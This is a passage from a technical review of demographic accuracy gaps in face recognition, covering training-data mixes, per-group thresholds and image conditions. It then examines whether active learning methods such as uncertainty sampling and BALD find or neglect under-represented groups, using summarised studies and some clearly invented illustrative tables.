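| Half Black, half White | 76.4 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 83.7 | 77.5 | 10.8 |
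| 25% Black, 75% East Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 72.1 | 71.0 | 1.9 |

Gwilliam and colleagues highlight the 30% mix, which had the same average accuracy as the balanced set and less spread between groups. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because another mix, with 28% Black faces, had a gap of 9.5 points. Small changes in the mix therefore moved the gap by as much as the supposed improvement. The wider pattern is more convincing, since mixes with many more Black faces generally had less spread than the balanced set, and mixes with many more White faces had more.

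Of all 89 mixes, the one with 25% Black and 75% East Asian faces gave the most even accuracy, but it was slightly or substantially less accurate than the balanced mix for every group. The mix with 60% Black faces raised accuracy on Black faces by more than four points without lowering it for any other group. A developer would choose the first mix to minimize the accuracy gap and the second to maximize worst-group accuracy.

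Most surprisingly, the half-Black, half-White set gave higher accuracy than the balanced set on East Asian and South Asian faces, though it contained none. In a separate test, a network trained only on East Asian faces scored 71.8% on East Asian faces, lower than networks trained only on White faces (76.4%) or only on Black faces (75.0%). The East Asian and South Asian photographs in the training set may be less useful than the others. Gwilliam and colleagues found that faces from these two groups filled an unusually large share of the photograph in BUPT-Balancedface compared with RFW. A network trained mostly on close-ups could do badly on smaller faces.

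This seems to contradict Huber and colleagues, whose network lost nine points on East Asian faces when it was trained without any. The amount of data may explain the difference. A network trained on 90,000 photographs is still learning to tell faces apart, and the most informative photographs help every group. A network trained on about a million has already learned most of that, and what it still lacks is specific to the missing group. Deployed systems are much closer to the larger network, so Huber and colleagues' result is the better guide for a developer deciding whether to include a group.

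Gwilliam and colleagues also compared the two ways of adding data. They started with 2,500 people from each group and ten photographs of each person, then added 12,500 photographs from one group. These were either five more of each existing person or ten each of 1,250 new people. Extra photographs of existing people improved accuracy much more than photographs of new people in every combination of added group and tested group except one. Extra photographs of existing White people helped accuracy on Black faces almost as much as on White faces. The advantage may not last once each person has dozens of photographs, but it matters for a small collection. Asking existing participants for more pictures may also be easier than recruiting new ones.

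Image generators offer another way to control the demographic mix of a training set. *SynthFaces* (2026) compares networks using the skewed error ratio, which is the highest group error divided by the lowest. Across five test sets, a network trained on demographically balanced synthetic faces had an average ratio of 1.10, against 1.53 for a network trained on faces from another generator, Vec2Face, but the balanced network was less accurate overall. A network can have a lower ratio and still make more errors on every group, since error rates of 10% and 11% give a ratio of 1.1, while 2% and 3% give 1.5. The group with the highest accuracy can also vary. In tests of networks trained on synthetic faces, *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) reports the highest accuracy for Indian faces and, in most cases, the lowest for Asian ones.

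### One threshold for every group

As in NIST's tests, a single threshold can give some groups more false matches than others. Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition: Too Bias, or Not Too Bias?*, measured this with Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), a test set of 20,000 photographs of 800 people, with 100 people in each of eight groups defined by gender and four ethnicities. With one threshold for everyone, false match rates differed between groups by a factor of up to about two. Women generally had more false matches than the system's developers would have intended, and most groups of men had fewer.

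Developers can correct differences in false match rates between groups by giving each group its own similarity threshold. For each group, they score many pairs of photographs of different people and choose the threshold that only, say, one pair in 1,000 exceeds. This takes far less data than training, because one photograph each of 1,000 people gives 499,500 pairs. When Robinson and colleagues did this, every group's false match rate came close to the target.

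Separate thresholds for each group did little to reduce missed matches. At a target false match rate of 10%, they raised the average share of genuine pairs the system accepted from 88.1% to 89.1%. The gap between the best and worst groups stayed at about three percentage points. The thresholds gave each group the same false match rate, but the network was still worse at telling apart faces in some groups.

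The system also needs a label for each person's group to choose the right threshold. Robinson and colleagues assumed that it had this label, and they report similar results when software estimated ethnicity instead. Such software makes mistakes, though. Gong and colleagues' classifiers were right about gender 85% of the time and about race 81% of the time on their data. A person put in the wrong group gets another group's threshold, and no threshold is correct for someone who belongs to two groups.

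Gong and colleagues instead changed the network so that selected layers apply different adjustments to each group's faces. They also added a training penalty that keeps photographs of one person about equally close together in every group. With the same balanced data and 50 layers, these changes cut the accuracy gap from 2.5 to 1.4 points, mostly by raising Black and East Asian accuracy by about one point each, without lowering White accuracy. The gap was 2.0 points when software estimated each person's race, so errors in group labels removed about half of the improvement.

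### Photographs that differ between groups

A test with equal numbers of people from each group can still be unfair if one group's photographs are darker or blurrier. Wu and Bowyer (2023) showed in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that the number of people and photographs in a verification test hardly matters. When they drew samples of 50, 100 and 200 people per group, the similarity scores had almost the same distribution each time. However, BFW and similar sets contain both nearly black and badly overexposed images, and they do not control the angle of the head.

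Wu and Bowyer built a test set from photographs with similar brightness, quality and head pose. They set the match threshold using White men and compared other groups' false match rates with theirs. The rate for Asian women was about 53 times as high in BFW and about 16 times as high in the controlled set. For Black women, the ratio fell only from about 36 to 30. Differences between the photographs seem to account for much of the excess for Asian women and little of it for Black women, although the two sets also contain different people.

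Considerable gaps remained among faces matched for image quality. In a harder subset of 3,600 photographs, five networks were on average 15 percentage points more accurate on White men than on Asian women. One network design had a gap of 15.6 points between its best and worst groups when trained on the MS1MV2 dataset, and 8.8 points when trained on the larger Glint360K. Accuracy for Asian women rose from 81.6% to 90.0%. Neither dataset was built to be racially balanced, so a large increase in total data can help the worst group even without balance.

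### Hair, pose and other features of appearance

The most detailed error analysis uses FHIBE, a Sony AI test set of 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people who reported their own pronouns, ancestry and appearance. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) ran existing models on these images and looked for features that were unusually common when the models made errors.

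Xiang and colleagues found that three face verification networks were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. They compared groups at the same false match rate of 0.1%, so a shared threshold does not explain the difference. They traced it to hairstyles, which varied more between photographs of these participants. A network gives two photographs of a woman with her hair up and then down a lower similarity score than two photographs of a man with the same short hair. The researchers suggest making the network robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more faces from the group. One way to do that would be to add photographs of the same women with different hair, which would probably help more than adding new women with one hairstyle each.

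Wu and Bowyer's measurements also suggest that hair, which can cover part of a woman's face, contributes to the gender difference. When they compared only pairs of images in which the visible areas of the two faces nearly coincided, the difference between men's and women's scores on pairs showing the same person shrank by about 24% on average. It shrank by 45% for Asian faces but grew slightly for Indian faces. On pairs showing different people, the gender difference grew for White and Indian faces, so the visible area of the face is at best a partial explanation.

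Face detection, which locates faces in an image, has the opposite gender gap. The models Xiang and colleagues tested were more accurate for "she/her" participants. For one of them, RetinaFace, an important factor was the absence of visible hair. Among "he/him" participants, this often meant baldness, which made the face harder to find. Among "she/her" participants, it was rarer and usually meant a close-fitting head covering that left the outline of the face clear. Adding more photographs of men in general would be an inefficient way to close the gap, because any shortage is of bald men.

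Person detectors, which find whole people in an image, were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE but for people with lighter skin on another benchmark, FACET. Xiang and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict the errors from the labels on each image. For one detector, errors were associated with how many points on the body, such as elbows and knees, were visible. Among images with many visible points, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant. A smaller sample makes any difference harder to detect, so some gap may remain. But the result suggests that the gap came mostly from hidden body parts rather than skin tone, and that the two benchmarks disagree partly because they contain different poses.

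Some differences may not be visible to a person. Huber and colleagues removed bands of coarse or fine detail from photographs and measured how much the similarity scores changed. Coarse detail mattered more for Black faces than for other faces, and fine detail usually mattered more for East Asian faces. These differences were mostly larger in the networks trained without any faces from one group. Huber and colleagues leave open whether reducing them would reduce the accuracy gap.

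### Diagnosing a gap before collecting data

A developer can test these explanations on photographs that already have labels. The easiest check is to set a separate threshold for each group and measure false matches and misses again. If the gap was mainly in false matches and it disappears, the developer can fix it without new training data, but must decide whether using group labels in the live system is acceptable. If a gap in misses remains, it has some other cause.

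Next, the developer can compare groups only on photographs with similar brightness, sharpness, pose and visibility. If the gap disappears, the developer can improve the cameras or lighting, or add training photographs that include those conditions. If it persists, the developer can label a sample of errors for features such as hairstyle, baldness, glasses and facial hair. If the errors are concentrated in faces with one feature, the developer can collect more photographs of people with that feature, a much narrower group than "women" or "Black people". All these comparisons need enough test photographs per group to detect a small gap.

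If the errors are spread across the group, the developer can test whether more data would help by retraining the network with half of the group's people removed. A clear fall in the group's accuracy suggests that more data would help, though doubling the data would raise accuracy by less than the fall because returns diminish. If accuracy doesn't fall, similar photographs would probably add little. In Gong and colleagues' study, for example, accuracy on White faces was no lower with 3,500 White people in the training set than with 7,000. Repeating the test with half of each person's photographs removed shows whether to recruit new people or to ask existing participants for more pictures.

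## Does uncertainty sampling find under-represented groups without being told who they are?

In several experiments, uncertainty sampling selected many more examples of rare kinds than random sampling did, although nobody had marked which examples were rare. It worked on synthetic letters, bird photographs and a celebrity face dataset, but did worse than random sampling at finding hate speech against religious groups that were missing from the seed set. The face experiment is the closest to the problem of accuracy gaps, but neither gender was rare in it.

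### Separating model uncertainty from noise

The simplest uncertainty score, least confidence, selects the photographs whose most likely label has the lowest probability. It cannot distinguish an unfamiliar face from one too blurred for anyone to judge.

BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, tries to separate the two cases. It collects several predictions for each photograph from slightly different versions of the model. A common way to get these versions, called Monte Carlo dropout, is to switch off a random part of the network each time. The score is

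BALD = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is. If the probability of "smiling" is *p*, then H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when the prediction is certain. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the separate predictions measures the uncertainty within each version, which estimates irreducible noise. Subtracting this noise from the total leaves model uncertainty.

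The table works through three invented faces, with four versions of a smile detector.

| | Probability of "smiling" from each version | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar face | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blurred face | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Face with a confident prediction | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

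Least confidence ranks the unfamiliar face and the blurred face equally because the predictions for both average 50%. BALD selects only the unfamiliar one. Labelling more faces like it should bring the versions of the model into agreement, and its BALD score then falls towards zero.

The confident prediction also scores zero, whether it is right or wrong. BALD measures disagreement between versions of one model, so it misses a rare face on which they all make the same mistake.

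Noise matters for faces because people often disagree about the right label. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) measures this disagreement in APPA-REAL, a set of 7,591 face photographs labelled with each person's real age and how old they look to others, and trains a network to predict how uncertain people are about each face. A developer with several people's labels for each photograph could use the same approach to avoid spending the labelling budget on faces that people cannot agree about.

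### Doubt about unfamiliar faces

Uncertainty sampling can find a rare group only if the model is less sure about its members, and there is some evidence that this happens with real faces. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) describes a network trained to predict age from 26,375 photographs of male actors. Model uncertainty was on average 14% higher on 10,918 new photographs of men than on the training photographs, and 168% higher on the same number of photographs of women. The average error differed much less, at 10.2 years for the new men and 11.8 years for the women. In a second experiment, uncertainty rose by only 27%, compared with 2% for test photographs that resembled the training set.

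*UMIX* (2022) reports a similar pattern for groups that are rare rather than absent. On CelebA and Waterbirds, estimated uncertainty was much higher for minority groups and broadly rose as a group's share of the training set fell. But the images were already labeled, and the method used uncertainty to reweight them rather than to choose new images to label.

A model can also be uncertain about a photograph because it contains an unfamiliar feature. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) trained several networks on CelebA photographs without glasses and traced part of their uncertainty on other photographs to glasses. The uncertainty due to glasses fell after further training on data that included them. But the analysis used the 100 test photographs on which uncertainty had fallen most, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

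None of these studies used the uncertainty to choose photographs for labelling. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) warned that a full active learning loop may draw a disproportionate share of its choices from one group when a group is small or the seed set is skewed. It proposed tracking how each subgroup's uncertainty differs from the majority's. It assumes that equal uncertainty across subgroups is a good outcome, but a model can be equally sure about two groups and still make more mistakes on one of them.

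### Letters in two colours

In *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021) ran the full active learning loop on synthetic images. Each image showed an "a" or a "d" in red or blue, and the model had to identify the letter. The colours stood in for demographic groups.

The study used two constructed datasets. In the rare-colour dataset, one colour had far fewer images, but both colours had the same mix of letters. In the misleading-colour dataset, each letter appeared mostly in one colour, which created a spurious correlation between colour and letter.

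The researchers used VGG-16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They labelled 50 images per round, computed BALD from 20 dropout predictions for each unlabelled image, and retrained from the original ImageNet weights after every round. They ran each experiment three times. The table gives the results with 10% of each dataset labelled, with accuracy in percent and the accuracy gap in percentage points.

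| How the labelled images were chosen | Rare colour: gap | Rare colour: accuracy | Misleading colour: gap | Misleading colour: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.67 | 88.5 | 10.73 | 87.2 |
| At random, with equal numbers of each colour | 2.40 | 90.7 | 10.34 | 86.9 |
| BALD | 2.11 | 94.1 | 3.56 | 91.7 |

The paper calls the accuracy gap "predictive parity", a term that usually means positive predictions are equally likely to be correct in every group.

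BALD reduced the gap by more than half on the rare-colour dataset and by two-thirds on the misleading-colour dataset. It also raised overall accuracy, so it didn't narrow the gap by making the model worse on the easier colour. Assuming each colour makes up half of the test set, worst-group accuracy rose from about 86% to 93% on the rare-colour dataset and from about 82% to 90% on the misleading-colour one.

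A strategy that chose equal numbers of each colour did no better than BALD on either dataset. On the rare-colour dataset, it closed the gap about as well, since the difference between 2.40 and 2.11 is within the noise. Its accuracy was 3.4 points lower, probably because it still chose images at random within each colour and so used labels on easy ones, while BALD could select informative images of both colours.

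Balancing the colours made little difference on the misleading-colour dataset because it already had many images of each colour. It lacked particular pairs of letter and colour, such as a red "a" when most are blue. Atighehchian's notebook *Can active learning preemptively mitigate fairness issues?*, which demonstrates the method, uses 10,000 images in which 90% of each letter has its usual colour. Starting from a random seed set of 500, BALD added more of the rare pairs than random selection did as the loop continued.

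The accuracy gap between colours is a poor measure of success on this dataset, though. A model that relied entirely on colour would label every blue letter "a" and every red letter "d". On a test set with equal numbers of each letter-colour pair, it would get half of each colour right, so its gap would be zero. The rise in accuracy from 87.2% to 91.7% is therefore better evidence that BALD reduced the model's reliance on colour.

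BALD did not remove the shortcut completely. Combining it with a training method that uses colour labels to make the network discard colour information narrowed the gap further, to 2.16 points. With REPAIR, which resamples a fully labelled dataset, the gap was 0.54 points.

The images were also easier than photographs of faces because the researchers generated them to avoid labelling errors and irreducible noise. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether BALD can tell a rare face from a bad photograph.

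### Birds on the wrong background

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested least confidence on Waterbirds, which contains pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of birds appear on the matching background, so a model can score well using only the background. Half of the test images have a matching background.

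The loop started with 40 labelled images, which would include about two mismatched ones on average, and added 320 more, five at a time. Uncertainty sampling chose mismatched images far more often than random selection did. It raised average accuracy by 11 percentage points over random selection, and accuracy on the mismatched images by about 25 points. It matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth as many labels.

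Uncertainty sampling probably selects mismatched images because they contain conflicting evidence. When a landbird is pictured over water, its shape suggests one answer and the background suggests the other, so the prediction is near 50% and least-confidence sampling selects the image. The developer doesn't need to know that backgrounds are the problem. The same mechanism could find blond men in CelebA, whose hair and gender suggest opposite answers to a model that has linked blond hair with women.

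The gains were smaller on the other datasets, which were not synthetic.

| Data | Gain in accuracy over random selection (points) | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 | 5 times |
| Wildlife camera photographs | 9 | 1.8 times |
| Photographs of people near trees or buildings | 2 | 1.6 times |
| Amazon reviews | 1 | 1.3 times |

On the reviews, the loop also chose more examples from rare product categories, which the model never received as an input.

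All these gains depended on pretraining, which means first training a network on a large general dataset. Networks trained from random weights gained nothing from uncertainty sampling or did worse than with random selection. On Waterbirds, such a network chose too many pictures with water backgrounds regardless of the bird, presumably because it had not learned to recognise birds well enough to detect a mismatch between bird and background. Even pretrained networks gained nothing on images of tumour tissue and satellite photographs, which look very different from the everyday images used in pretraining.

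Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by making the relevant features easy to separate in the embedding. Without any further training on Waterbirds, a simple classifier applied to the pretrained embedding identified the combination of bird and background for 40% of images, compared with 31% for an untrained network and 25% by guessing. This fits their suggestion, but the difference is modest, so separability may be only part of the explanation.

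This suggests that a developer working with faces should start active learning from a network that already represents them well. Whether such a network is uncertain about people from under-represented groups depends on the task. A bird on the wrong background is rare because it combines two familiar features that seldom appear together. A face from an under-represented group may have no such conflict between features, so the model may apply what it learned from other faces without being uncertain.

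### Finding rare examples without improving accuracy on them

An active learning loop can find rare examples without making the final model better at them. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play*, using census records to predict high income and online comments to detect toxic language. The rare groups in the census records were high earners who were women or not white. In the comments, the groups were defined by the identity mentioned, such as Muslim or female, and whether the comment was toxic.

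Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes uncertainty unreliable for rare groups. A network tends to discard features that do not help it predict the label. If the discarded features distinguish a rare group, the network represents its members like everyone else and is as confident in its predictions for them as for the majority.

Their remedy, introspective self-play, works without group labels.

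1. Train several models, each on a different part of the labelled data.
2. For each labelled example, compare the predictions of the models that trained on it with those of the models that did not. A large difference suggests that the rest of the data contains few similar examples, so the example probably belongs to an under-represented group.
3. Train a new model to predict both the task label and this difference, which forces it to keep the features that mark rare examples.
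4. Use the new model's uncertainty to choose the next batch.

The loops started with random seed sets of 2,500 of the 32,561 census records and 50,000 of the 405,130 comments. They ran for eight rounds, by which point they had labelled about half of each dataset. The table shows the share of all rare-group examples each method had found by then and the final model's worst-group accuracy, both in percent.

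| | Census: found | Census: worst group | Comments: found | Comments: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 47.5 | 65.9 | 55.6 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary uncertainty sampling | 79.1 | 65.8 | 85.2 | 53.9 |
| Introspective self-play | 83.9 | 75.3 | 86.7 | 59.7 |

Ordinary uncertainty sampling found 79% of the rare census examples, but its worst-group accuracy was no higher than with random selection, partly because the comparison favours random selection. Liu and colleagues gave extra weight to rare groups when they trained the final models. They used true group labels to do this for the randomly chosen data, but used the model's training errors instead for the data from uncertainty sampling.

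Another comparison gave models identical final training on either data chosen with self-play or random data, and scored each model by the average of its overall and worst-group accuracy. On the census records, the chosen data scored 71.9%, against 69.2% for random data. When both final models used self-play's estimates to give rare examples more weight, the scores were 77.0% and 69.2%. On the comments, the chosen data scored 70.2% against 69.8% without this reweighting and 75.8% against 77.6% with it. Better selection therefore clearly helped only on the census records, where the gain was larger with reweighting. Most of self-play's advantage on the comments seems to come from the final training.

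The large budget also limits how far these results apply. Labelling a random half of the pool would already find about half of every group. The tests do not show how well self-play would do with a budget of 1% or 2%, where a developer most needs help.

### Seed sets that miss a group

These loops all started from random seed sets, which usually include a few rare examples. If the seed set has no examples of a group, the model is more likely to make confident mistakes about that group. Two studies on text tested ways to select examples beyond those the model is uncertain about.

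*D-CALM* (Hassan and Alikhani, 2023) spreads its choices across the pool of unlabelled texts. It sorts the texts into ten clusters of similar content, estimates the model's error rate in each, and gives each cluster a share of the next batch in proportion to that rate. For example, if two clusters had error rates of 10% and 40%, a batch of 50 labels would be split 10 and 40. It then divides each cluster into as many smaller clusters as it has labels and selects the text the model is least certain about from each one.

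With the language model BERT, D-CALM beat plain uncertainty sampling in 32 of 40 comparisons and random selection in 33, across eight text datasets and five budgets between 100 and 300 labels. After one round on a hate speech dataset, plain uncertainty sampling had chosen on average more than 25 examples directed at Jews and fewer than five directed at people of colour. D-CALM chose twice as many examples directed at people of colour.

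D-CALM needs a separate labelled set to estimate the error rates, with about 500 examples for the hate speech data and up to 2,400 for other datasets. That is more than the whole labelling budget in the experiments, and a developer might do better to train on those labels. The model's task was also to predict the target of the hate speech, so its uncertainty was directly about the target, whereas a smile detector does not predict demographic groups.

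In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) deliberately left groups out of the seed set. They used social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech directed at a religious group. The seed set held 50 examples of hate speech against Muslims, 50 other comments, and no hate speech against any other religion. Each of eight strategies then chose 1,000 more comments over ten rounds, and they repeated the experiment 25 times. They ran a similar test on news articles, with a seed set that included world news but not sport.

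The table gives the percentage of examples that the final model correctly identified in the test set.

| | Hate speech against missing groups | Hate speech against Muslims | Missing news topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 17 | 49 | 56 |
| Least confidence | 2 | 10 | 90 |
| BALD | 9 | 23 | 87 |
| Discriminative active learning | 55 | 53 | 91 |

On the news articles, nearly every strategy recovered the missing topic. On the hate speech data, both uncertainty methods did worse than random selection because the model confidently classified hate speech against other religions as harmless.

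The strategy that worked, discriminative active learning, trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones by their embeddings, and selects the comments that look least like those already labelled. It does not use the first model's predictions. Of the 101 hate speech comments it chose, 94 (93%) were directed at the missing groups, although these groups were the targets of only 64% of the hate speech in the pool. A random draw of 1,000 comments would contain about eight such comments.

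The result is encouraging but does not show that the method works in general. For every final model, fewer than a fifth of the comments it flagged were actually hate speech against a religious group. Core-Set, another strategy that looks for examples far from the labelled ones, found no more of the missing groups than random selection did, and Silcock and Löwe could not explain the difference. In a pool of face photographs, the images least like the labelled ones would probably include badly cropped or blurred pictures as well as people from missing groups.

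### Tests on real faces

Ng, Sharmanska and colleagues, in *Disagreement-based Active Learning for Robustness Against Subpopulation Shifts*, ran one of the few tests of uncertainty sampling on photographs of faces. They altered CelebA to link gender with the label the model had to predict. Two of the four combinations of gender and label each made up 2% of the pool, and the other two each made up 48%. They started with 100 random photographs, added ten per round, and averaged the results over ten trials. A random starting set of that size has about a 13% chance of including no photographs from a given rare combination.

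The first models relied heavily on gender, with a correlation of about 0.75 between gender and the predicted label. Uncertainty sampling reduced this reliance and increased the share of rare combinations of gender and label among the labelled photographs. After about 500 labels, it had caught up with the researchers' own method, which needs a group label for every photograph it selects. Random selection still had lower average and worst-group accuracy.

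This supports the idea that uncertainty sampling can weaken a spurious correlation in real face photographs without group labels, as it did with the birds. It is only weak evidence about groups that are themselves rare, because men and women each made up half of the pool and only some pairings of gender and label were rare.

Other studies on real faces test related ideas. *Fairness Without Harm* (2024) chose which CelebA photographs to label by their estimated influence on the model rather than by uncertainty. It predicted attributes such as smiling and youth, starting with a seed set of 2% of the training photographs and adding 256 labels per round. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation* (2022) trained a face detector on CelebA, using model uncertainty to reweight photographs that already had labels, and tested it on the more diverse FairFace dataset.

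It is hard to find tests that start with a pool where one ancestry or skin tone is rare, choose photographs by uncertainty, and then measure the accuracy gap, even though FairFace and UTKFace both include race labels. It therefore remains unproven that uncertainty sampling would find more darker-skinned women in a pool where they are scarce, or that labelling their photographs would make a classifier more accurate for them. The benefit is even less clear for face verification, because a new person matches none of the identities the network learned, so high uncertainty may mean only that the person is new.

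A developer can cheaply check whether uncertainty sampling finds an under-represented group in their own data. Suppose the group makes up 5% of the pool and uncertainty sampling selects a batch of 1,000 photographs. Random selection would include about 50 members of the group, and usually between 36 and 64. If people record the group of every photograph in the batch and find 100 members, uncertainty sampling is selecting the group more often than random selection would. If they find 20, it is selecting the group less often, and the developer should change the selection method before buying labels for the next batch.

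## When does active learning widen the gap?

Active learning widens an accuracy gap when it keeps selecting examples that do not help the group with the most errors, or when the new labels mislead the model about that group. This can happen if the seed set lacks the group, the score measures the wrong kind of uncertainty, the labels are biased, the model labels its own data, or a developer prunes too much data. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, text, brain scans and everyday images, though the experiments on self-labelling used faces.

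### A group missing from the seed set

Suppose a developer trains a smile detector on 100 photographs of a company's staff, none of whom is over 70. The pool holds 10,000 photographs, including 500 of people over 70. Among the staff, creases beside the eyes appear mostly during a smile, so the model learns to associate creases with smiling. It labels nearly every older face "smiling" with about 95% confidence. Half of the older people in the pool are smiling, so its accuracy on them is about 50%.

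In each round, least-confidence sampling picks the 100 photographs with predictions closest to 50%. These all show younger people with faint or half-hidden smiles. The table shows invented accuracies, in percent, for three rounds.

| | Labels so far | Labels of older people | Accuracy, younger | Accuracy, older | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | 100 | 0 | 84 | 50 | 82.3 | 34 |
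| Round 1 | 200 | 0 | 88 | 50 | 86.1 | 38 |
| Round 2 | 300 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 88.0 | 40 |
| Round 3 | 400 | 0 | 92 | 50 | 89.9 | 42 |

Random selection would have added about 15 photographs of older people by the end. A developer who watched only overall accuracy would see it improve in every round and miss that the gap grew by eight points. In Silcock and Löwe's text experiment, selection also favoured familiar examples. Only 39% of the hate speech selected by least-confidence sampling targeted the missing religions, compared with 64% in the pool.

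A simple fix is to choose part of each batch at random. With 20 random photographs in every batch, the chance of labelling at least one older person within three rounds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. However, only the label of an older person who isn't smiling would contradict the model's prediction, and the chance of labelling at least one such person is about 78%. If that label makes the model less sure about older faces, uncertainty sampling will start to select them.

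A skewed seed set does not always widen the gap. In *Look and You Will Find It*, Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen (2023) simulated a bank that checks card payments for fraud. The true fraud rate was 10% for both men and women, but in the seed set of 6,500 payments it was 30% for one gender and 5% for the other. Each day for 25 days, 3,340 new payments arrived, analysts checked 5% of them, and the bank retrained its model.

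When the analysts checked only the payments that the model rated most suspicious, the skew reinforced itself, as the model flagged more payments by the gender with the inflated fraud rate and false accusations against that gender increased. The researchers then set aside 10%, 25% or 50% of the checks for uncertainty sampling. The checks became more balanced between the genders, and the differences in error rates shrank, most at 50%. Random checks were also more balanced, but at a low rate they did not improve the model's error rates.

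The bank's problem was easier than the smile detector's in several ways.

- **Both groups were present from the start.** The bank's model had the wrong fraud rate for each gender, but it had examples of both. The smile detector had no older faces at all and was confidently wrong about them.
- **Every label was correct.** The simulated analysts never made a mistake, so each check helped to correct the skew.
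- **The alternative was worse.** Uncertainty sampling replaced some checks of the most suspicious payments, a rule that directs scrutiny to the group the model already suspects.

The simulation also used a single artificial dataset, and Weerts and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation. It shows that uncertainty sampling can correct a model's skewed picture of a group, but not that it can discover a group the model has never encountered. Weerts and colleagues also warn that uncertainty sampling may keep choosing cases that are hard to predict from the available information, even when more labels would not help.

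### A score that measures the wrong uncertainty

An uncertainty score can favour the wrong group even when the seed set includes every group. The problem is easiest to see in segmentation, where a model marks which points of an image belong to an object. The model gives an uncertainty for each point, and the developer has to combine these into one score per image.

In *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this on synthetic brain scans. The model had to outline the left caudate, a small structure deep in the brain. The researchers added an extra distortion to the caudate in half of the 312 scans, which made it harder to outline. The two halves stood in for demographic groups.

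Models were first trained on 126 scans without active learning. The table gives the results for the stronger of two distortion levels. The Dice score measures how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (exact match).

| Training scans | Dice score, harder group | Dice score, easier group |
|---|---|---|
| Half from each group | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Harder group only | 0.89 | 0.88 |
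| Easier group only | 0.75 | 0.93 |

An active learning loop that increasingly selects scans from the easier group will do badly on the harder one. The researchers tested this with seed sets of ten scans, split 50/50, 80/20 or 20/80 between the harder and easier groups. The loops then added four scans at a time, up to a total of 86.

Global entropy averages uncertainty over the whole scan. It tended to add scans from the easier group and generally had the worst accuracy and equality. Localised entropy averages uncertainty only over the predicted caudate and a margin around it. It tended to add scans from the harder group, even though it didn't use group labels. Random selection moved towards an equal split from every starting point.

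Danaee and colleagues suggest that uncertainty elsewhere in the scan swamped the uncertainty that mattered. Suppose the caudate and its margin fill 10,000 of a scan's roughly 2.2 million points, or about 0.5%. If their average uncertainty doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 bits, the average for the whole scan rises by only 0.0009 bits. A slightly noisier background could easily change the score by more than that.

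Their full method also multiplies each scan's localised entropy by a weight for its group. For each group, it takes the average Dice score of all labelled scans, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation. A softmax then converts these values into weights that add up to one. For example, if two equally large groups score 0.80 and 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the values are 0.5 and −0.5, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A scan from the lower-scoring group then counts about 2.7 times as much as an equally uncertain scan from the higher-scoring group.

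On the more strongly distorted scans, the difference between the groups at the end of the loop was 0.018 with this method and 0.069 with global entropy. But random selection often had the best average Dice score, especially in the early rounds. The difference can also shrink because the model does worse on the easier group. In the first table, training on the harder group alone nearly removed the difference, but it raised the harder group's score by only 0.01 and lowered the easier group's by 0.05.

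The result applies most directly to face models that make many predictions per photograph, such as those that outline the eyes, lips and hair. A smile detector makes only one prediction per photograph, so there is nothing to average, but blur can still distort its uncertainty score.

### Labels that are biased against a group

More labels from a group help only if the labels are correct. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) define label bias as a mismatch, more common in one group than in another, between the recorded label and what the developer wants to predict.

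Labels and measurements can be less accurate for one demographic group for three reasons. The developer may record a convenient substitute for what they want to measure. An American healthcare algorithm used medical spending to measure medical need, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients because they had received less care for the same illnesses. An instrument may also be less accurate for one group. Pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Finally, the people who label the data may judge groups differently. Annotators have been more likely to call tweets in African American English offensive.

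Label bias can make the group it harms look like the group the model serves best. Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 test photographs, half of them showing a smile. Annotators wrongly mark 100 smiling people in group A as "not smiling" and label group B correctly. A model that has learned the annotators' habits might then have these accuracies:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against the annotators' labels | 100% | 95% |
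| Measured against the truth | 90% | 95% |

Any rule that gives the next labels to the group with lower accuracy would give them to group B. Labelling more of group A would not help either, because the new labels would contain the same mistakes as the old ones.

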